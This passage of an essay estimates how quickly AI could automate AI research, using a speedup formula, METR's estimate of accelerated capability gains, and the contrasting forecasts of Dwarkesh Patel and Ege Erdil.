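If a fraction f of the work becomes k = 100 times faster, the overall speedup is about 2 when f is 50%, 9 when f is 90% and 50 when f is 99%. Their argument for modest effects therefore holds only if judgment, or some other bottleneck, takes up a large share of the work and stays slow. They don't claim to know that it will, and they call their findings tentative. They also say it remains to be seen whether open-ended research is on the critical path to AI that improves itself.

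Progress can speed up considerably while people still choose the goals. Naam cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's internal index of model capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, probably in large part because of AI-assisted research. Economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. If AI caused all of the acceleration, and the index tracks the speed of research, the formula implies that agents had taken over at least 1 − 1/1.9, or about 47%, of the work people used to do. That would still leave room for people to make the important choices.

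Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics.

This forecast assumes that what happened in mathematics will carry over to AI development. Mathematicians had already posed most of the famous problems that AI solved, and a solution to such a problem is either right or wrong. AI development has some goals of this kind, such as training a model to a given error in less time. For its other goals, agents would have to learn to choose aims about as fast as they learned to prove theorems, or make up for poor choices by trying many more ideas.

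How far extra attempts can replace judgment depends on the time and resources each attempt takes. If an expert's ideas work one time in five and an agent's one time in a hundred, the agent needs 20 times as many attempts on average. That hardly matters when an experiment takes a minute, but if each attempt is a training run that occupies a large data centre for weeks, the agent would need much better judgment before anyone let it choose what to try. Extra attempts also help only if someone can recognise the successful one, which agents have trouble doing on open questions.

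Ege Erdil, a researcher who took part in a debate that Patel published on 27 November, expects a longer wait. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will yield AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. A date that late requires at least one part of the work to stay hard to automate for well over a decade. Research judgment could be that part, but if models acquire it within a few years, the forecast would require another bottleneck, such as computing power or physical experiments.
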